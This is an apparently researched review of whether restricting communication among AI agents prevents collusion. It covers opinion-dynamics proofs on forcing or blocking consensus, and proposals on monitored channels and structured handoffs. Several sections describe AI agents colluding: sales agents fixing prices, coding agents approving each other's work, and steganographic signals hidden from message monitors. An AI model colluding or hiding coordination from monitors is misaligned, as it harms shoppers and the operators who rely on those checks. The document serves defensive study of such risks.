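# Can limiting which AI agents may message each other prevent collusion? Evidence from opinion models, experiments and incidents

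## The question and the models behind it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by setting prices, writing code or answering customers. Companies now run such agents in groups, and whoever runs a group can decide which agents may message each other. Several researchers have proposed limiting these messages as a safeguard against collusion. Here, collusion means coordination by two or more agents that benefits them or their shared aim and harms the objective or the people they should serve.

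*From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematical study of how conversation changes people's opinions to at least 1956. In some of the models that came out of this work, whoever decides who talks to whom, and when, can force a whole group to agree or keep it permanently divided. The question is whether an operator of AI agents has the same control, and whether using it would stop the agents from colluding.

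### Who may message whom

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an online marketplace where several large businesses sell the same kinds of goods. Each business has a sales agent that sets prices and writes product listings, with instructions to maximise the business's profit margin. The marketplace's terms forbid price collusion. We can add to this example that the marketplace also runs the system through which the agents can message each other about shared deliveries or faulty stock.

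The marketplace can limit contact in several ways. It can put each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no route to the others. It can give the agents a shared board, a file or page that all of them read and write. It can send everything through a central coordinator, as is already common in commercial coding tools, where one agent hands out sub-tasks to worker agents that run in parallel. Or it can keep a list of permitted links and block all other traffic. The marketplace can also restrict what a message may contain. Reid and colleagues recommend "structured handoffs", in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. An insurance agent, for example, would pass on only a claim number, a policy number, a date and an amount.

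A communication graph shows which agents can message each other, with agents as points and permitted channels as lines. Agents in separate sandboxes are points with no lines. A coordinator with ten workers forms a star with ten lines. A board that ten agents share joins every pair, which makes 45 lines. The star has far fewer lines, but it is still connected, because a path runs between any two workers through the coordinator. If the coordinator passes on what it receives, one worker can affect another without messaging it directly.

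Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, which includes a file that one agent writes and another reads as well as a message. They interviewed companies in mid-2026 and report that few organisations deliberately connect agents across business functions. Office agents working for different people may still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The actual links between agents may therefore differ from the graph the operator drew.

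A communication plan is a rule that fixes which agents interact at each step, for example agents 1 and 2 first, then agents 2 and 3. Lorenz and Urbig (2007) call this a "communication regime" in *About the Power to Enforce and Prevent Consensus by Manipulating Communication Rules*. The graph determines which plans are possible, but even when every pair may talk, the order in which they do so can vary.

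### Two families of opinion model

In these models, an opinion is a number that an agent holds and can change. For the sales agents, let 0 stand for selling at cost and 1 for charging the monopoly price, so an agent with opinion 0.4 favours a price two fifths of the way from cost to the monopoly price. Consensus means that all agents hold, or approach, the same opinion. Opinions can also stop changing without consensus, for instance when the agents split into two camps that each hold a different opinion.

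The older family works by repeated averaging, and its standard form comes from DeGroot's *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). DeGroot had in mind a committee whose members each start with their own estimate of an unknown quantity. Each member gives itself and every other member a fixed weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In each round, all members replace their opinions with the weighted average they get from these weights. A member at 0.2 that puts weight 0.5 on itself, 0.3 on a colleague at 0.6 and 0.2 on another at 0.9 moves to 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46. Noorazar and colleagues explain that the group reaches consensus if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least one member's starting opinion contributes to everyone's current opinion, directly or through others. The final value is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and a member's share in it depends on who listens to that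 member and who listens to those listeners. A member gives a colleague the same weight however far apart their opinions are.

Bounded confidence models drop that last feature. Agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a fixed bound, ε. This is based on selective exposure, people's tendency to avoid those who disagree with them. Two versions dominate. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) kept DeGroot's simultaneous rounds but had each agent average only the opinions within its bound, including its own. Deffuant, Weisbuch and others (2000) had agents meet in random pairs and compromise if their opinions were within the bound. In both versions, the set of agents that can influence a given agent changes as opinions move, which makes the mathematics much harder than DeGroot's.

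The pairwise version is the one that matters most for a planner, since it has an explicit slot for who meets whom. In the notation of Lorenz and Urbig, when agents i and j meet at step t:

```
if |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| < ε:
    x_i(t+1) = (1 − μ) · x_i(t) + μ · x_j(t)
    x_j(t+1) = μ · x_i(t) + (1 − μ) · x_j(t)
otherwise:
    both opinions stay as they are
```

The cautiousness parameter, μ, is the fraction of the distance to its partner's opinion that an agent moves in one exchange. It is greater than 0 and at most 0.5. Despite its name, a smaller μ means a more cautious agent. At 0.5, the two agents meet in the middle.

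In an example with ε = 0.25 and μ = 0.4, three sales agents start at 0.40 (A), 0.60 (B) and 0.75 (C). A and B meet first. They are 0.20 apart, which is inside the bound, so A moves to 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.48 and B moves to 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.52. Their average is still 0.50, but the gap between them has shrunk to 0.04. B then meets C, which is 0.23 away and also inside the bound, and they move to about 0.61 and 0.66. All three are now within 0.18 of each other, so any pair can still influence each other, and if they all keep talking they converge to about 0.58.

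If the agents start from the same opinions but B and C meet first, B and C move to 0.66 and 0.69. A, still at 0.40, is then 0.26 from B, just outside the bound. Later meetings cannot close the gap, because B and C can only settle at 0.675, which is even further from A. The order of meetings alone therefore determines whether these three agents, with the same ε and μ, agree or split permanently. Lorenz and Urbig replaced the random meetings of the original model with an order chosen by a planner, and proved the limits within which a planner can force or block agreement this way in groups of any finite size.

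### Proposals to limit contact between AI systems

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, makes the case for limiting contact between AI systems. Drexler wanted to use very capable question-answering systems on hard problems, including AI safety, without trusting any single one. The obvious way is to have other systems check the answers, but the usual objection is that the checkers would collude with the systems they check. Drexler replied that collusion depends on circumstances, most of which the designer chooses.

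Drexler listed six circumstances that make collusion easier: there are few actors; partial collusion is enough; the actors resemble each other; information can flow between any pair of them; they decide repeatedly and can observe each other's actions; and they all know that these things hold. He republished the list, with new comments dated 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The six opposite circumstances, including "constrained communication", make collusion harder. Drexler added that a good engineer would want most of these anyway. For example, a sparse communication graph keeps components from depending on each other in unwanted ways, so the safeguard should have little downside.

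This argument comes from elementary game theory and depends on all six conditions together. Drexler did not try to say how much the communication limit does alone. Collusion was also easier to prevent in his main case, because a system that answers one question with no memory of earlier ones has little chance to build up an understanding with anybody. The sales agents in the marketplace, by contrast, change their prices repeatedly and can see what the others charge, which Drexler lists among the circumstances that help colluders.

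Critics also argue more generally that if systems far more capable than their overseers would all do better by cooperating, each may work out how the others reason and cooperate without communicating. Drexler's answer is to make the systems diverse. Systems that differ in knowledge, objectives and roles, including some assigned to catch misconduct by the others, have little reason to count on each other. The main question is whether colluders need a channel at all, because if they do not, cutting channels only makes collusion less convenient.

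In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) started from cartels. They sorted the measures people use against collusion under five headings (sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, governance) and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Limits on contact appear under several headings. As a sanction, a platform can disable the channels of agents it caught colluding, or restrict them to a few counterparties. As market design, it can confine messages to what the task needs and filter free-form chat before any collusion starts. As governance, it can rotate the partners an agent deals with.

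The market-design measures draw on human precedents that limit what competitors can learn about each other. In an open ascending auction, bidders can signal their intentions and immediately punish a rival who breaks an agreement, whereas sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the agreed price without immediate detection. In a 2016 container shipping case, the European Commission made carriers stop publishing non-binding announcements of future prices, without fining them. Both measures make it harder for firms to check whether others are keeping to an agreement, which is one requirement for a stable cartel, but neither stops firms from meeting in private.

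Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that restricting messages has drawbacks. Agents that cannot talk freely also cannot cooperate well on legitimate work. Agents cut off from direct messages may still coordinate through timing, the order of their actions or faint correlations in their outputs. Restrictions can also interfere with other safeguards, because an agent with no channel cannot report a cartel it belongs to. The researchers base their case for restricted messaging on precedent and reasoning, and they leave the size of the effect open.

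Idowu and colleagues recommend rotating agents' partners. They argue that stable partnerships let agents build and police an understanding, so constant reshuffling should weaken it. But in an opinion model based on repeated averaging, reshuffling helps an opinion spread through the whole group, because everyone eventually comes into contact with everyone else. Each argument may be right about the mechanism it describes. An operator who rotates partners is assuming that collusion among AI agents works more like a bargain that needs enforcing than like an opinion that spreads.

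Reid and colleagues, the most practical of the three, also suggest that operators use a list of permitted traffic to confine agents to monitored channels, mainly to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents. To counter collusion, they recommend structured handoffs, because agents without free text have fewer ways to discuss strategy. This measure applies to what they call explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss a plan. They distinguish it from tacit collusion, which agents reach by watching each other's actions, and steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals in ordinary-looking text or in the size and timing of their bids. They also warn operators against training agents to avoid whatever a message monitor flags, because this would reward the hidden kinds of collusion.

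Reid and colleagues observe that price collusion usually benefits the companies that deploy the agents, at shoppers' expense. A business whose sales agent has quietly stopped competing has no reason to cut the agent's links. They therefore want the marketplace to act as the planner and impose the controls on every participant through its shared rules. A company that runs its own team of coding agents has its own reason to impose controls, because it bears the damage if the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it settle into approving each other's work.

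### From opinions to collusion

None of these proposals draws on the opinion models. To carry the models' results over to AI agents one has to assume three things:

- A coordinated position behaves like a shared opinion. The agents can place it on a scale, hold it to a greater or lesser degree and approach it in steps, and colluding amounts to arriving at the same point.
- AI agents update as the models say. In an exchange each moves some fraction of the way towards its partner and, in the bounded confidence family, does not move at all when the partner is too far off. Nothing else in the conversation pushes it anywhere.
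- The planner controls all contact. Every channel through which one agent can affect another is on the planner's graph, shared files and visible prices included, and the planner can open or close each one at will. For their strongest results Lorenz and Urbig also have the planner know every agent's opinion.

A planner's control depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a framework of rules, and the open internet, where agents interact with unfamiliar agents and nobody is in charge. Only the first has a single party with authority over all the agents and the medium that connects them.

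Consensus differs from collusion even if all three assumptions hold. Agreement is often what the operator wants. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes system-wide agreement the goal of responsible design, meaning that agents understand each other and reach trustworthy decisions together. A planner who prevented all agreement would stop such a system from working. Agreement can also be a mistake. Reid and colleagues describe "false consensus", in which agents persuade each other of a wrong answer or share it from the start because they run on similar models. They cite a comparison by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which exchanged no messages. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, which benefits nobody.

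Collusion doesn't require consensus in the group and may need only two agents. Suppose a planner keeps ten agents in two camps of five that never influence each other. By the models' standard this is a complete success, because the group will never agree. Yet 20 of the 45 possible pairs are within a camp and can still talk, and any one of those pairs may be enough for collusion. Drexler's list covers this under partial collusion: a plan that works with two participants is much harder to prevent than one that fails unless everybody joins.

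Colluders may also have to act differently from each other. One of the cartels Idowu and colleagues describe is that of the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, which the European Commission fined a combined €329 million in 2025. The two had exchanged sensitive information, agreed not to poach each other's staff and divided up geographic markets. If an opinion model used a number from 0 to 1 to represent how hard a company competes in a given country, the company that got the country would be at 1 and the one that stayed out would be at 0. The model would place them as far apart as possible even though their collusion was complete. A modeller can fix this by defining the opinion as a company's view of who gets which country. Both companies then hold the same opinion, so the model counts the same conduct as full agreement.

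## Proofs for agents that ignore distant opinions

Lorenz and Urbig kept the pairwise bounded confidence rule but let a planner choose which two agents meet at each step. They looked for the value of the bound ε below which no plan can bring the group to consensus, and the value above which no plan can keep it divided.

When two agents influence each other, one opinion rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so the group's average opinion never changes. The planner can therefore affect whether the group agrees, but any agreement will be on the average of the starting opinions. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (Thompsky, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Lorenz, which implies that each agent's opinion approaches a fixed value, whatever the order of meetings. If every pair keeps meeting, any two agents approach either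 the same value or values at least ε apart, because agents closer than that would keep moving toward each other.

Suppose five of the marketplace's sales agents, numbered 1 to 5, hold opinions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 respectively on the scale from cost to monopoly price. Let ε = 0.5, and let μ = 0.5, so that agents who influence each other meet halfway. At the start, each agent can influence only its direct neighbours, because agents two places apart differ by exactly 0.5 and the rule requires a difference of less than ε.

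### Forcing agreement

The forcing threshold, which Lorenz and Urbig write as ε_low, is the smallest ε at which some plan brings a given group to consensus. It is at least as large as the largest gap between neighbouring opinions. If ε is smaller than a gap, the agents on each side ignore those on the other, and averaging keeps every agent within its own side's range of opinions. The largest gap among the five sales agents is 0.25, so their forcing threshold is at least 0.25.

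An ε just above the largest gap may still be too small, because an agent that compromises with its lower neighbour moves away from its upper neighbour, and the gap between those two can grow beyond ε. The planner has to bring the agents together without opening such a gap.

Lorenz and Urbig's plan for this is the "phone chain of closest". The planner lines the agents up by opinion and has agent 1 talk to agent 2, then 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and so on to the top, after which the chain starts again at the bottom. One round for the five sales agents goes like this:

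| Meeting | Distance before it | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.438 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.469 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.531 | 0.766 | 0.766 |

All four distances are below 0.5, so every meeting has an effect. The distances grow along the chain because each agent has just moved down when it meets the next one up. For example, agent 2 starts 0.25 below agent 3 but has dropped another 0.125 by the time they meet. In general, the distance at each meeting is the original gap plus μ times the distance at the previous meeting.

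Proposition 1 uses these distances to put limits on the forcing threshold. Let g_i be the starting gap between agents i and i+1, and d_i the distance between them when they meet in the first round:

```
d_1 = g_1
d_i = g_i + μ · d_(i−1)
    = g_i + μ · g_(i−1) + μ² · g_(i−2) + … + μ^(i−1) · g_1

largest g_i  ≤  forcing threshold  ≤  largest d_i
```

For the five sales agents, the forcing threshold therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.469, and the chain works at ε = 0.5.

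The chain also has to work in later rounds. Lorenz and Urbig show that the largest gap shrinks in the first round and say that the same procedure covers the rest. That step needs more argument, because the distances depend on how the gaps line up as well as on the largest gap. Let D be the largest distance in one round. After the round, the gap between agents i and i+1 is (1 − 2μ) · d_i + μ · d_(i+1), which is at most (1 − μ) · D. For the last pair, only the first term remains. Each distance in the next round is one of these gaps plus μ times the distance before it, so it is at most (1 − μ) · D + μ · D = D. No meeting in the second round therefore spans a larger distance than the largest in the first. Keeping track of the exact terms shows that the largest distance in each round is at most 1 − μ^(n−1) times that of the round before, where n is the number of agents. The distances therefore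 go to zero, and the group converges. In a large group this factor is extremely close to 1, so the proof guarantees agreement but gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

The five sales agents need only two rounds to bring all their opinions within ε of each other. After the second round, the opinions are about 0.219, 0.375, 0.570, 0.668 and 0.668, a range of 0.449. Averaging can never widen that range, so from then on the planner can let anyone talk to anyone, and the group converges to 0.5. However, Chatterjee, Diaconis and colleagues (2019), in *A phase transition for repeated averages*, proved that pairwise averaging can bring every set of starting values to exact equality in finitely many steps only if the group's size is a power of two. This is why the definition of consensus includes opinions that approach each other without becoming equal.

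The largest gap matters most because the effect of earlier gaps shrinks quickly. With μ = 0.5, the gap just below a meeting counts for half in the distance, the one below that for a quarter, and the next for an eighth. Even if every gap were as wide as the largest, the distances would stay below the largest gap divided by 1 − μ. With μ = 0.5, an ε of twice the largest gap is therefore always enough, regardless of how many agents there are or how far apart the two most extreme ones start.

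Agents that move less at each meeting are easier to bring to consensus. With μ = 0.1, the chain brings the five sales agents to consensus at any ε above 0.278, barely more than the gap of 0.25 between neighbours. Each agent moves only a tenth of the way towards its lower neighbour, so it ends up only slightly further from its upper one. Something similar happens when meetings are random. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an argument that when agents move slowly, those with intermediate opinions stay in place for longer, which gives more extreme agents time to join a cluster near the centre.

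The planner can also start the chain at the top. Suppose that four agents hold 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, again with μ = 0.5. If the chain starts at the bottom, the first two agents to meet are 0.4 apart and the later pairs are only 0.3 and 0.25 apart, so any ε above 0.4 is enough. If it starts at the top, agent 2 has already moved up by the time it meets agent 1, and they are 0.475 apart, so ε must be above 0.475. Starting at the bottom matches the lower limit in Proposition 1, so no other plan could work with a smaller ε for this group.

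For the five sales agents, another plan works at any ε above 0.4375, while the chain needs ε above 0.469. The planner has agents 3 and 4 talk first, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 2 and 3, 1 and 2, and finally 4 and 5. The widest distance at any of these meetings is 0.4375, and at the end all five agents are within 0.4 of each other. No plan works at 0.4375 or below, so that is the group's exact forcing threshold. This can be checked by hand because only neighbours are ever close enough to influence each other, and every sequence of meetings soon either opens a gap of at least 0.4375 or reaches a point where any further movement would open one.

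Lorenz and Urbig suspected that their upper limit was not exact, but they tried other plans without proving a better general result and left the exact forcing threshold as an open question. A related problem in *Water transport on finite graphs* (2025) suggests that good plans may be hard to find when some pairs can never meet. Neighbouring barrels on a network level out their water in pairs, and the task is to choose the order that raises the water in one barrel as high as possible. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every network, though simple cases such as a line or a network in which all pairs are linked have explicit solutions. The barrels have no confidence bound, so the result does not carry over directly to the forcing threshold.

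In *Bounded confidence dynamics and graph control*, Li, Motsch and Weber (2020) forced consensus by changing how agents move instead of who meets whom. They used a continuous-time version of the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which each agent drifts towards the average of everyone within its bound. Under their "no one left behind" rule, an agent stops moving if it would pull away from another agent that is close to dropping out of its range. They proved that the group then always converges to consensus, as long as a chain of agents within range of each other connects everyone at the start. For opinions on a single scale, this condition means that no initial gap between neighbours exceeds the bound, so a planner who could impose the rule would never need a bound larger than the largest gap. An operator of AI agents, though, would have to control how the agents update their views, which requires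 much more power than choosing who may talk.

### Splitting a group for good

A planner can easily prevent consensus by cutting one agent off forever, because that agent keeps its opinion whatever ε is. Lorenz and Urbig therefore give the planner the harder task of dividing the group so that it stays divided after the planner steps back and any agent can talk to any other in any order. The blocking threshold, which they write as ε_high, is the largest ε at which some plan can do this.

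With ε = 0.5, a planner can use two meetings to split the five sales agents into two camps. Agents 1 and 2 talk and both move to 0.125, then agents 3 and 4 talk and both move to 0.625. Agent 5 stays at 1. The gap between the two pairs is now 0.5, which is just too wide for agents on opposite sides to influence each other. If agents 3, 4 and 5 keep talking, they settle at 0.75, which leaves the two camps 0.625 apart.

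This plan begins with the same meeting as the phone chain. The group can still reach consensus if agent 3 talks to agent 2 next, but it never will if agent 3 talks to agent 4 instead, even if the planner lifts all restrictions immediately afterwards. A temporary restriction on who talks to whom can therefore divide a group permanently.

Proposition 2 gives the blocking threshold exactly:

```
blocking threshold = the largest value, over k = 1, …, n − 1, of

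    (average of the n − k highest starting opinions)
  − (average of the k lowest starting opinions)
```

For the five sales agents, cutting between agents 2 and 3 gives 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Cutting off agent 1 alone gives 0.625 − 0 = 0.625, and the other two cuts give the same result. When opinions are evenly spaced, the planner can therefore cut anywhere. Lorenz and Urbig state the proposition for μ below 0.5, but the argument also works at 0.5.

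To show that a planner can achieve this value, Lorenz and Urbig take the best cut and let agents talk only to others on their own side. Each side's average stays fixed, so if both sides reach internal agreement, they end up separated by exactly the distance given by the formula. If that distance is at least ε, they can no longer influence each other. If one side fails to agree internally because ε is too small, it has a permanent gap of its own. The other side lies entirely above or below that side, so none of its agents are in the gap to bridge it.

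The printed proof stops there, without showing that no other plan could split the group at an even larger ε. Suppose a plan has split the group permanently and, after free contact, all opinions have settled. Some k agents are then at the bottom and the other n − k at the top, with an empty gap of at least ε between them, so the average opinions of the two camps are at least ε apart. It is therefore enough to show that the average of the k lowest opinions and the average of the n − k highest can never be further apart than they were at the start.

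Write m for n − k and consider the sum of the m highest opinions. Suppose that an agent at a meets an agent at b, where a is the higher opinion. Both end up somewhere between b and a, and their total stays the same. Now pick any m agents after the meeting and add up their opinions:

- If the pick includes both of the agents that met, or neither, its sum is the same as before the meeting.
- If it includes only one of them, that agent's opinion is now at most a. Before the meeting, the same pick with the agent at a in that place had a sum at least as large.

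A meeting therefore never raises the sum of the m highest opinions. Since the total for the whole group is fixed, the sum of the k lowest never falls. The gap between the two averages therefore never grows, so the final gap cannot exceed the formula's value. Chatterjee and colleagues note the underlying fact for agents that meet halfway, and they compare the process to a government that repeatedly picks two people and makes them share their wealth equally. However it picks the pairs, the total wealth of the m richest people never rises.

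Above the blocking threshold, temporary restrictions have no lasting effect. If ε is 0.7, the five sales agents will converge to 0.5 once they can all talk again, however long a planner has kept them in separate camps, so only permanent separation would prevent this.

Below the threshold, a split still leaves the agents in each camp free to collude. This plan may help them do so, because it works by getting the agents within each camp to agree. At the end, three of the five sellers favour a price three quarters of the way from cost to monopoly. Shoppers would still have two sellers near cost, whereas full consensus would put all five at 0.5.

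### The effect of group size

A planner can choose between agreement and division only if ε lies between the two thresholds. For the five sales agents, this range runs from 0.4375 to 0.625. The three agents from the introductory example, at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75 with μ = 0.4, have a forcing threshold of at most 0.23 and a blocking threshold of 0.275. Their ε of 0.25 lies between these, so the order of their meetings could decide the outcome.

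Very small groups can leave the planner with no choice at all. Suppose that three agents start at 0, 0.5 and 1, with μ = 0.5. Whichever neighbours talk first, they end up 0.75 away from the third agent. If ε is above 0.75, the group will agree as long as everyone keeps talking, and otherwise it will split. As the group grows, the planner gains control over a wider range:

| Evenly spaced agents, μ = 0.5 | Largest gap | Phone chain works if ε is above | Planner can split the group up to ε = |
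|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.469 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.505 |

Simulations usually start from random opinions drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the largest gap between neighbouring opinions is much wider than the average one. Lorenz and Urbig estimate the largest gap with Whitworth's formula, a classical result about the spacing of random points. Its expected size among n agents is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n−1)) / (n+1), which is about 0.26 for ten agents and 0.0075 for a thousand. With μ = 0.5, an ε of around 0.015 would therefore typically let a planner force a thousand agents to agree, while ten agents might require an ε of about 0.5. The forcing threshold shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but the teams of AI agents that companies run today may be too small to benefit much from this.

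The blocking threshold for random opinions tends to 0.5 as the group grows. If a planner cuts the scale at c, the lower camp averages about c/2 and the upper camp about (1 + c)/2, so the averages are about 0.5 apart wherever the cut is. In a finite group the threshold can be higher, as it is for the five sales agents, so a planner can sometimes prevent consensus even when ε is above 0.5.

Fortunato (2004), in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus*, had already found the 0.5 threshold in simulations with random meetings. He tried four kinds of network: one linking every agent to every other, a square grid, a random network, and a "scale-free" network in which a few agents have very many links. For each network and each ε, he ran between 500 and 1,000 simulations and counted how often all agents ended with the same opinion. In the fully linked group of 10,000 agents, this almost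 never happened up to about ε = 0.46 and always happened above 0.5. The other networks showed the same pattern, and the jump became sharper as the groups grew.

Fortunato also gave an informal explanation, which he said was not a rigorous proof. Agents near the bottom of the scale can hear opinions between 0 and ε, so they gather around ε/2. Agents near the top gather around 1 − ε/2. The two clusters are then 1 − ε apart, which is less than ε if ε is above 0.5, so they merge in the middle. The merged cluster can then reach everyone else.

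Proposition 2 shows that if any two agents in a large group can meet, no plan a planner could choose will keep the group apart once ε is above 0.5. This covers random meetings, which are one such plan. Lorenz and Urbig took the result to hold for every connected network, but their argument relies on any two agents being able to meet eventually. Suppose one agent at 0 is linked to three agents at 0.6, another at 1 is linked to three at 0.4, and the agents at 0 and 1 are linked to each other. If ε is 0.58, every linked pair is too far apart to interact, so none of the eight opinions ever changes. The formula gives a blocking threshold of only 0.571 for these opinions. When links are missing, a planner can therefore have more power to keep a group divided than Proposition 2 allows, even if the communication graph is connected.

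Below 0.5, Fortunato's result holds when meetings are random but not when a planner arranges them, because the phone chain can unite a large group at a far smaller ε. Lorenz and Urbig expected, but did not prove, that the orders leading to consensus become vanishingly rare among random ones as the group grows. Lanchier later proved a version of the result for an infinite line of agents who talk only to their direct neighbours. Hirscher (2014) reports in *The Deffuant model on ℤ with higher-dimensional opinion spaces* that these agents are certain to agree if ε is above 0.5 and certain to split if it is below, while the case of exactly 0.5 was still open. In a finite group with random starting opinions, Hirscher adds, any ε between 0 and 1 can lead to either outcome. Lanchier and Li (2020), in *Probability of consensus in the multivariate Deffuant model on finite connected graphs*, found a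 minimum probability of consensus that depends on ε and the distribution of starting opinions, but not on the size or shape of the network.

Many simulation studies put the threshold for random meetings near 0.3 instead of 0.5. Deffuant and colleagues found that a thousand agents reached consensus in nearly every run once ε was above 0.3. The thresholds differ because Fortunato counted a single outlier as a failure to reach consensus, while the earlier studies ignored very small clusters. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, explains that one large central cluster forms once ε is above roughly 0.27, but small groups of outliers can survive near the ends of the scale until ε reaches 0.5.

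For collusion, the lower figure is probably more relevant, since a cartel of nearly all sellers does most of the damage of a complete one. Idowu and colleagues advise rotating agents' partners. If an operator does this at random, the model predicts that most agents will gather around one opinion when ε is above about 0.3 and will split into several clusters when it is well below. If ε is 0.4 and the operator instead separates the half of a large group with lower opinions from the half with higher ones for a while, the group could end up in two equal camps, at about 0.25 and 0.75, that never reunite.

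### What the planner has to know

Lorenz and Urbig's planner knows every agent's opinion, but it needs only a ranking of those opinions to run the phone chain. Neighbours in the ranking who move at most halfway towards each other never swap places, so the planner can rank the agents once and then follow a fixed timetable. To predict whether the chain will succeed, it also needs to know ε, μ and the sizes of the gaps between neighbours' opinions. To split a group permanently, it needs to know which agents belong on each side and whether the two sides' average opinions are more than ε apart.

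A wrong estimate of ε can undo a split. Suppose the planner believes ε is 0.5 when it is really 0.55. After the two meetings that divide the five sales agents, the gap in the middle is 0.5, and the planner lifts the restriction. But agents 2 and 3 can still influence each other, so the group may reunite. If the planner had waited until the upper camp settled at 0.75, the gap would have been 0.625 and the split would have held. A planner who is unsure of ε should therefore keep the camps apart longer, but if ε is above 0.625, waiting will not help.

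The planner also needs control over every meeting until the outcome is safe. In the phone chain with ε = 0.5, one unplanned conversation between agents 3 and 4, just after agents 1 and 2 have talked, makes consensus impossible. An unplanned conversation does less damage to the splitting plan in this example. If agents 2 and 3 talk when they should not, the opinions become 0.125, 0.313, 0.313, 0.75 and 1. The planner can still split the group, though in a different place, by having agents 4 and 5 talk, which takes both to 0.875 and opens a gap of 0.563 below them.

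Both propositions assume that all agents share the same ε and that the two partners in an exchange move equally far. Lorenz describes how, with random meetings, a mixture of agents with bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 can reach consensus, although each value alone is far below the usual threshold. An agent with the larger bound may move towards one with the smaller bound that does not move at all, so the group's average can drift, and the final consensus may be far from the initial average. The proof of Proposition 2 depends on a fixed average, so a planner cannot rely on its formula to predict when a split will last in such a group.

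## Proofs for agents that always listen

In models of the older family, an agent never ignores an opinion because it is too far away. DeGroot's committee members keep the same weights forever, but a planner who opens and closes channels changes the weights from round to round:

```
x_i(t+1) = a_i1(t) · x_1(t) + a_i2(t) · x_2(t) + … + a_in(t) · x_n(t)
```

Here a_ij(t) is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's opinion in round t. Each agent's weights still add up to 1, and a closed channel has weight 0. Most of the theorems also assume a minimum weight, α. An agent always puts at least α on its own opinion, and whenever it listens to another agent, it gives that agent at least α too, even if it rarely listens.

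### Links that come and go

In 1995, Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles that move across a plane at the same speed and keep turning to the average direction of themselves and their near neighbours. All the particles could end up heading the same way, although their neighbours kept changing and no particle led the others. In *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (2003), Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved a condition that guarantees this. All the directions converge to a single one if time can be divided into consecutive stretches of limited length so that the links appearing during each stretch together form a connected graph.

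The graph therefore never has to be connected at any one moment. Suppose the marketplace opens one two-way channel a day among its five sales agents, first between 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, and then repeats the cycle. The group converges even though three of the agents can talk to nobody on any given day.

Moreau (2003) showed in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* that with two-way links, the stretches can be of any length. The wait between contacts can grow from a day to a month to a year, and the group still reaches consensus as long as the links that keep recurring connect everyone, directly or through others.

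An average always lies between the highest and lowest opinions that go into it, so the group's highest opinion can never rise and its lowest can never fall. To show that the two must also approach each other, the proof rescales the opinions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and starts with a set that contains only the agent at 1.

- While the agents in the set talk only to each other, none of them can fall below the set's lowest opinion.
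- Sooner or later one of them exchanges opinions with an outsider. If everyone in the set was at c or above, the outsider puts at least α on such an opinion and moves to at least α · c. The agents in the set keep at least α on their own opinions, so they also stay at or above α · c. The outsider now joins the set.
- After at most n − 1 such steps the set contains all n agents, and nobody is below α^(n−1).

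The distance between the extremes has then shrunk to at most 1 − α^(n−1) times what it was, and the same argument applies to the next cycle. For five agents with α = 0.1, this guarantees a reduction of only one part in ten thousand per cycle. Convergence is usually far faster, but the guarantee holds for any order of contacts.

### One-way links

This argument fails for one-way links, such as a file that one agent writes and another only reads. An agent in the high set can then listen to an outsider with a low opinion without the outsider hearing anything from it, so the set may lose its high opinions before passing them on.

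*Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking* (Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with three agents that start at 0, 0 and 1. Agent 1 listens to agent 3 until it is almost at 1, and then agent 3 listens to agent 2 until it is almost at 0. One agent is again near 1 and two are near 0, but the agents have changed places. The process repeats with the roles rotated, and each stage lasts longer than the one before, so the moving agent stops closer to its target each time. If the remaining gaps add up to less than a half, the group never agrees, even though every link keeps recurring.

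This trick works only if the stages keep getting longer. If every recurring link reappears within some fixed number of rounds, and these links let every agent influence every other, the agents reach consensus even when all links are one-way. Moreau's weaker condition requires only that, in every stretch of some fixed length, at least one agent's influence can reach all the others. He proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a group to converge at a speed that does not depend on when it starts.

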